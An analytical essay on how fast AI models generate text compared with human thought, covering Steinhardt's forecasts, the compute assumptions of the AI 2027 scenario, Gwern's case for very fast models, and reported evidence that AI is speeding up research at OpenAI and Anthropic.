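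The reply to the engineer was that a brain-sized version, with 10¹⁵ such circuits, would cover about two square kilometres. Light takes about 3 microseconds to travel one kilometre, so a single clock could not tick much faster than 300,000 times a second. The engineer answered that designers would use thousands of chips, each with its own clock, and connect them by light. That removes the need for a common clock, but the layers still have to run in order. The engineer conceded that nobody is likely to build such a machine, because slower systems that share their hardware get more value from the same silicon and power.

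The closest existing product is Taalas's HC1, which has a small model's parameters built into it and takes just under 2 microseconds per layer. If a layer of nerve cells takes a millisecond, as the engineer assumed, the HC1 is about 500 times as fast, which is far less than a million times.

### Steinhardt's forecast for 2030

In 2023 Steinhardt made a more careful forecast, based on measured speeds instead of clock speeds. He took the speed of human thought as 380 words per minute, or about 500 tokens per minute at four tokens to three words. He timed models as they counted upwards and fitted a line to the results to separate writing speed from the fixed delay. GPT-4 wrote 493 tokens per minute, about human speed, and GPT-3.5 wrote 1,641, about three times as fast.

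His central forecast for 2030 was five times human speed, with 25th and 75th percentiles of 0.5 and 20 times. He expected better chips and software to raise the speed and larger models to lower it, but was very unsure of the net effect. In his own tests, making a model k times as large slowed it by a factor of about k^0.6, close to Erdil's square-root rule.

Five times human speed is about 42 tokens per second. Leading models already ran at 45 to 80 tokens per second in late 2026, or 5 to 10 times human speed by his measure. GPT-6 Astra was nearly six times as fast as GPT-4. Anthropic's fast mode, at roughly 140 to 170 tokens per second, is near the top of his range.

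The comparison makes today's models look somewhat too fast, because Steinhardt's figure was for GPUs producing as many tokens as possible in total, whereas commercial services give up some throughput to serve each user faster. At the high-throughput end of the InferenceX curve described earlier, each user gets 25 tokens per second, or three times human speed. Models may also slow down again before 2030 if they get larger.

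#### Paying for more speed

Steinhardt thought that an operator could make a model much faster by paying more for each token. By his forward-pass calculation, a model can run k² times as fast if each token costs k times as much. With k = 5, a model running at five times human speed would run at 125 times human speed, or about 1,040 tokens per second, at five times the price per token.

Actual prices are fairly close to this rule for small speedups. It implies that a 2.5-fold speedup should cost about 1.6 times as much, and Anthropic charges twice as much. The rule fails for large speedups, probably because Steinhardt left fixed delays out of his formula. On the InferenceX curve, going from 25 to 260 tokens per second makes each token about 30 times as expensive, while the rule predicts 3.2 times. Steinhardt's list of GPUs also showed that this method offered less speed on the H100 than on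 the A100, because arithmetic had improved more than memory.

Cerebras's 981 tokens per second is still 118 times human speed by his measure. Operators can therefore buy roughly the speed he predicted, but it comes from unusual chips with very fast memory, not from spreading a model over a larger number of ordinary GPUs.

#### How many copies?

A company that has trained a model can use the same computing power to run it. Steinhardt estimated the amount of work this allows as

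years of human work = training operations ÷ (operations per token × 500 tokens per minute × minutes in a year)

GPT-3 took 3.1 × 10²³ operations to train and uses 3.5 × 10¹¹ per token, so its training compute could produce about 3,400 years of work. For 2030, Steinhardt assumed a training run of 10²⁸ operations, 33,000 times as large. Developers normally divide extra compute between a larger model and more data, so the compute per token grows only with the square root of the training compute. The amount of work therefore rises by a factor of √33,000, or about 180. GPT-3 was also too large for the data it learned from, and correcting for this adds another factor of four. After allowing for a shortage of good text, Steinhardt estimated 1.8 million years of work, with a range of 0.4 to 10 million.

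He concluded that 1.8 million copies at five times human speed could each do a year's work in 2.4 months, or that 360,000 copies at 125 times human speed could do so in three days. The second claim does not follow from his rule, under which raising the speed 25-fold cuts total output to a fifth. The chips that ran 1.8 million copies at the lower speed could therefore run only 14,400 at the higher one, and those copies would still take 2.4 months to do 360,000 years of work. Finishing in three days would require about 25 times as many chips.

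His assumption about training is still possible. Kaplan reported that most of Anthropic's 2026 models used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Going from 10²⁶ to 10²⁸ in four years would take growth of about 3.2 times a year, a little below the fourfold yearly growth that outsiders have estimated for the past.

### Which human speed?

Steinhardt's figure of 380 words per minute comes from a study by Korba, which found that people think in short fragments of a few words. The same thoughts come to about 4,200 words per minute when written out as complete sentences. Choosing one figure over the other changes the result 11-fold, which is a larger change than any recent generation of chips has made.

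The table compares several human speeds with the speeds of two AI models. GPT-6 Astra is listed at 47 tokens per second, and Gemma 4 31B at 3,431 tokens per second, which it reached on Nvidia's Groq rack.

| Human activity | Words per minute | GPT-6 Astra, times human speed | Gemma 4 31B on the Groq rack, times human speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast typing | 60 | 35 | 2,570 |
| Speaking | 160 | 13 | 960 |
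| Reading | 300 | 7 | 510 |
| Thinking, in flashes of words | 380 | 5.6 | 410 |
| Thinking, in full sentences | 4,200 | 0.5 | 37 |

The best row to use depends on the task. Typing speed is a reasonable comparison for drafting a letter or a program, although people also stop to think. For working through a hard problem, one of the rows for thinking is better. Steinhardt warned that even these comparisons are inexact. A model writes out its reasoning at length, so each of its words does less than a word of human thought. However, some of what it writes, such as code or arguments backed by references, would take a person much longer to produce.

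One reader of the forum post argued that AI has been far faster than people at every task it has mastered. The author replied that the size of the lead varies from about 20-fold for writing text to more than 10 billion-fold for multiplying whole numbers. The discussion also produced a counterexample from 1997, when a chess program on an ordinary computer could match the best human players only if it had far more time than they did. People tend to say that AI has mastered a task once it is both good and fast at it, so they don't count tasks it does well but slowly.

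### The speeds in AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025, follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, that focuses on AI systems that can speed up AI research. In it, OpenBrain has 50,000 reliable agents at 15 times human speed in September 2026, and 330,000 superhuman AI researchers at 57 times human speed in October 2027.

In *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, Dean (2025) explains how a company might reach such numbers. Dean assumes that people think at 10 words a second, or 600 a minute, which is faster than Steinhardt's 380 words a minute. The last column of the table is the scenario's estimate of how many times faster AI research goes than it would without AI.

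| Quarter of 2027 | Copies | Tokens per second for each copy | Parameters, trillions | Research speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 300,000 | 230 | 10 | 4 times |
| Second | 400,000 | 290 | 10 | 10 times |
| Third | 500,000 | 360 | 5 | 50 times |
| Fourth | 600,000 | 430 | 2 | 2,000 times |

Dean's summary gives a higher figure for the end of the year, a million copies at 50 times human speed, or about 670 tokens per second.

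The calculation starts from an imagined 2027 chip with 17.8 TB of memory and a bandwidth of 720 TB per second. A model with 10 trillion parameters takes up 5 TB at 4 bits per parameter, which leaves room for the KV caches of 440 users. Producing one token for each user means reading 16 TB, which the chip can do 45 times a second. A thousand such chips would run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens per second each. If the operator instead spreads each model over ten chips and serves only ten users with it, the thousand chips would run 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens per second each. Dean's forecast for early 2027 lies between these two extremes.

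The fast extreme is too optimistic because it assumes that the chips never wait for one another. For Dean's 250-layer model, the delays that Davies and colleagues use for large groups of chips would add about 1.1 milliseconds to each token, cutting the speed from 1,350 to roughly 540 tokens per second. The delay matters less at the forecast's average speeds, where each token already takes several milliseconds.

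Dean's guess about hardware has held up better. He assumed that a leading AI company would have its own inference chip in 2027, and OpenAI says in *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* that it now has working chips with measured results. About 83 of its Jalapeño chips would together match the memory of Dean's imagined chip and have 1.8 times its bandwidth. They may arrive late for the scenario, since Shan and colleagues expect most of the early output at the end of 2027.

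The leading models' ordinary services provide 45 to 80 tokens per second, which is slower than the scenario's 15 times human speed, or 200 tokens per second by Dean's measure. AI companies could run models faster for their own researchers than for customers, but they don't publish those speeds.

Even on the scenario's numbers, AI would do a small share of the world's thinking, measured in raw operations. Dean expects the world's AI chips to equal 100 million H100s by the end of 2027, or about 10²³ operations per second. The post on clock speeds uses an estimate of 10¹⁵ operations per second for each brain. At that rate, eight billion people perform about 80 times as many operations as the chips would.

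The team behind the scenario has since built a more detailed forecasting model with a slower start. Under one author's central settings, AI was speeding up software research by a factor of only 1.1 when the team presented the model. An automated coder must also be efficient in this model, so an AI that could do the work only at enormous expense would not yet qualify.

### Gwern's case for very fast models

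The essayist Gwern argues in *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* that people who worry about very intelligent AI should also consider AI that is no smarter than a person but much faster. Extra speed can make up for limited intelligence, especially in a contest. A trader who is a nanosecond faster may win most of the trades. A robot hand with a fast camera can win every round of rock-paper-scissors by seeing the opponent's move as it forms. A virus has no intelligence, yet it can reproduce too fast for its victims to respond.

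In a Cerebras demonstration, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model finished a programming task in 1.5 seconds at 1,500 tokens per second. Gwern guesses that this time could fall to about 10 milliseconds through methods such as programming languages that need fewer tokens, shorter hidden reasoning, smaller models trained to imitate larger ones, faster clocks with extreme cooling, and chips with the model wired in. Gwern also thinks running ten fast copies and keeping the best answer could match a model ten times as large.

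Taalas's hardwired HC1 generates 17,000 tokens per second, or 170 tokens in 10 milliseconds. The Cerebras demonstration had time for up to 2,250 tokens, so the program would have to be about 13 times shorter to run on the HC1 in that time. The HC1's model also has only 8 billion parameters.

The larger difficulty is shrinking the model without losing its ability. Gwern imagines halving a model a dozen times. If that refers to its parameters, a 70-billion-parameter model would shrink to about 17 million, and no model of that size comes near human-level programming. Gwern's case is therefore more convincing for narrow contests, where a small model can be good enough, than for general work. Gwern also doubts that anyone needs complicated programs within milliseconds, and notes that a slightly cleverer controller can sometimes make up for being much slower.

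### Does faster AI speed up research?

Steinhardt expected fast models to help most with work that suits their skills, needs little data that is slow to collect from the outside world, and breaks into steps that someone can check. Mathematics meets all three conditions, but AI research meets them only partly, because the training runs that test an idea take just as long no matter how quickly a model produces it.

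Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* describes three ways AI could speed up its own development: writing better software for training and running models, designing better chips, and helping to build more chip factories. Forethought expects companies to automate the software work first. Software improvements also take effect soonest, because training a new model takes much less time than building a factory. If better software alone isn't enough for runaway progress, adding better chips could still produce it, and if that isn't enough, adding more factories could.

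Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find. Suppose one doubling of software efficiency takes a year and lets a company run twice as many AI researchers. If the next doubling needs 1.5 times as much research, it takes nine months and progress accelerates. If it needs three times as much, it takes 18 months and progress slows.

The example assumes that twice as many researchers do twice as much research. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* sets out the objection that they would do less than twice as much, because they would compete for the same computers for experiments. The scenario's answer is that better researchers waste less computing power. Sceptics reply that this may require AI that is already smarter than human researchers, in which case the reduced waste can't explain how AI reaches that level.

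Dean's figures show how much the scenario asks of better researchers. Dean accepts that experiments will become a bottleneck, and raises their share of the company's computing power from 6% in 2026 to 35% in late 2027. Between the first and last quarters of 2027:

- the total output of all the copies, in tokens per second, rises 3.7 times;
- the computing power for experiments rises 5.4 times;
- the research speedup rises 500 times.

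Each unit of computing used for experiments must therefore yield over 90 times as much progress as it did nine months earlier. Chip speed contributes very little to that increase, and nearly all of it has to come from better judgement about what to try.

#### Evidence from OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, gives the most detailed public account of AI doing AI research. Between March and October, the share of tasks that agents completed alone rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for those that would take four to eight hours. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them, and 25% for writing the code that serves models. Researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so better models may not explain the whole increase.

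The amount of agent work grew much faster, from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). More than two thirds of the researchers ran at least four agents at once by mid-October, and over a tenth ran 16 or more. OpenAI thus got more work out of AI largely by running more copies for longer.

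Agent work has grown 11-fold, but the pace of progress in the models themselves has so far risen far less. On OpenAI's version of Epoch AI's capability index, the best models gained 16.4 points a year from August 2025, 17% faster than Epoch AI's own estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. This increase is uncertain because the two figures cover different periods and use different versions of the index. Some of the agents' work may improve models later, because a research result takes months to reach a finished model.

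OpenAI's researchers credited nearly all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra to humans, although some who worked on pretraining had developed ideas with Codex. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* reports that agents still struggle to plan experiments, and that work that looks finished can contain mistakes people must correct. A faster agent would produce such work sooner, but someone would still have to check it.

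OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their agents for three months. The median answers were 40% of their team's staff or 30% of its computing power. This suggests that computing power is harder to spare than staff, though hypothetical questions are weak evidence. In an earlier report, described in Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), OpenAI likewise expected computing power to become more of a constraint as other obstacles disappear. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, when both agents and computing power had become more plentiful.

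#### Evidence from Anthropic

The best evidence of a real acceleration comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. It found that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to excerpts in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this. It also saw no major bottleneck for the next 12 months, but has little confidence in that finding.

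METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If so, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. In informal polls, which METR considers very weak evidence, Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures for their own work, up to 12 times. Both figures could be right, because a company that did 45% of its work 12 times as fast, and the rest at its usual speed, would be about 1.7 times as fast overall.

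Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who agrees that AI speeds up the company's research but says it is hard to tell exactly how much. METR also warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

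Naam is more sceptical in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He says part of Anthropic's gain came from catching up with its rivals, and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. That is compatible with METR's finding about training compute, since a company can also spend more on experiments, data and staff. Naam calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of only about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, whereas forecasts based on benchmarks gave tasks more than 30 times as long.

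The evidence fits a modest acceleration, up to about twofold at one company, better than it fits no effect or the scenario's larger multiples. Faster text generation is probably not the main cause, because ordinary services are still far slower than the scenario assumed.

#### Chips and factories

AI already makes existing chips more productive. OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol to improve the training of its draft models for speculative decoding, and Engineering Leadership's *How OpenAI Optimized AI Agents For Scale* reports that this raised token-generation efficiency by more than 15%. Such a change doesn't require a new chip, which is why Forethought expects software to improve first.

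Better chips would still take time to arrive even if design became almost instant. Design took nine of the roughly 22 months between the start of OpenAI's Jalapeño project and the planned deployment. AI that worked 50 times as fast would finish the design in less than a week, but the whole project would still take about 13 months. Faster design also wouldn't shorten the years TSMC needs for a new manufacturing process, or the time needed to build a factory.

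Dean makes similar allowances, expecting limits on packaging and memory to hold the growth in chip production to 1.65 times a year through 2027, and a shortage of wafers to slow it to about 1.25 times a year after that. In the forecast, automated research raises the efficiency of the average new chip in 2027 by 9%, from 2.2 to 2.4 times that of an H100. The scenario has AI research running 2,000 times as fast in the same year.
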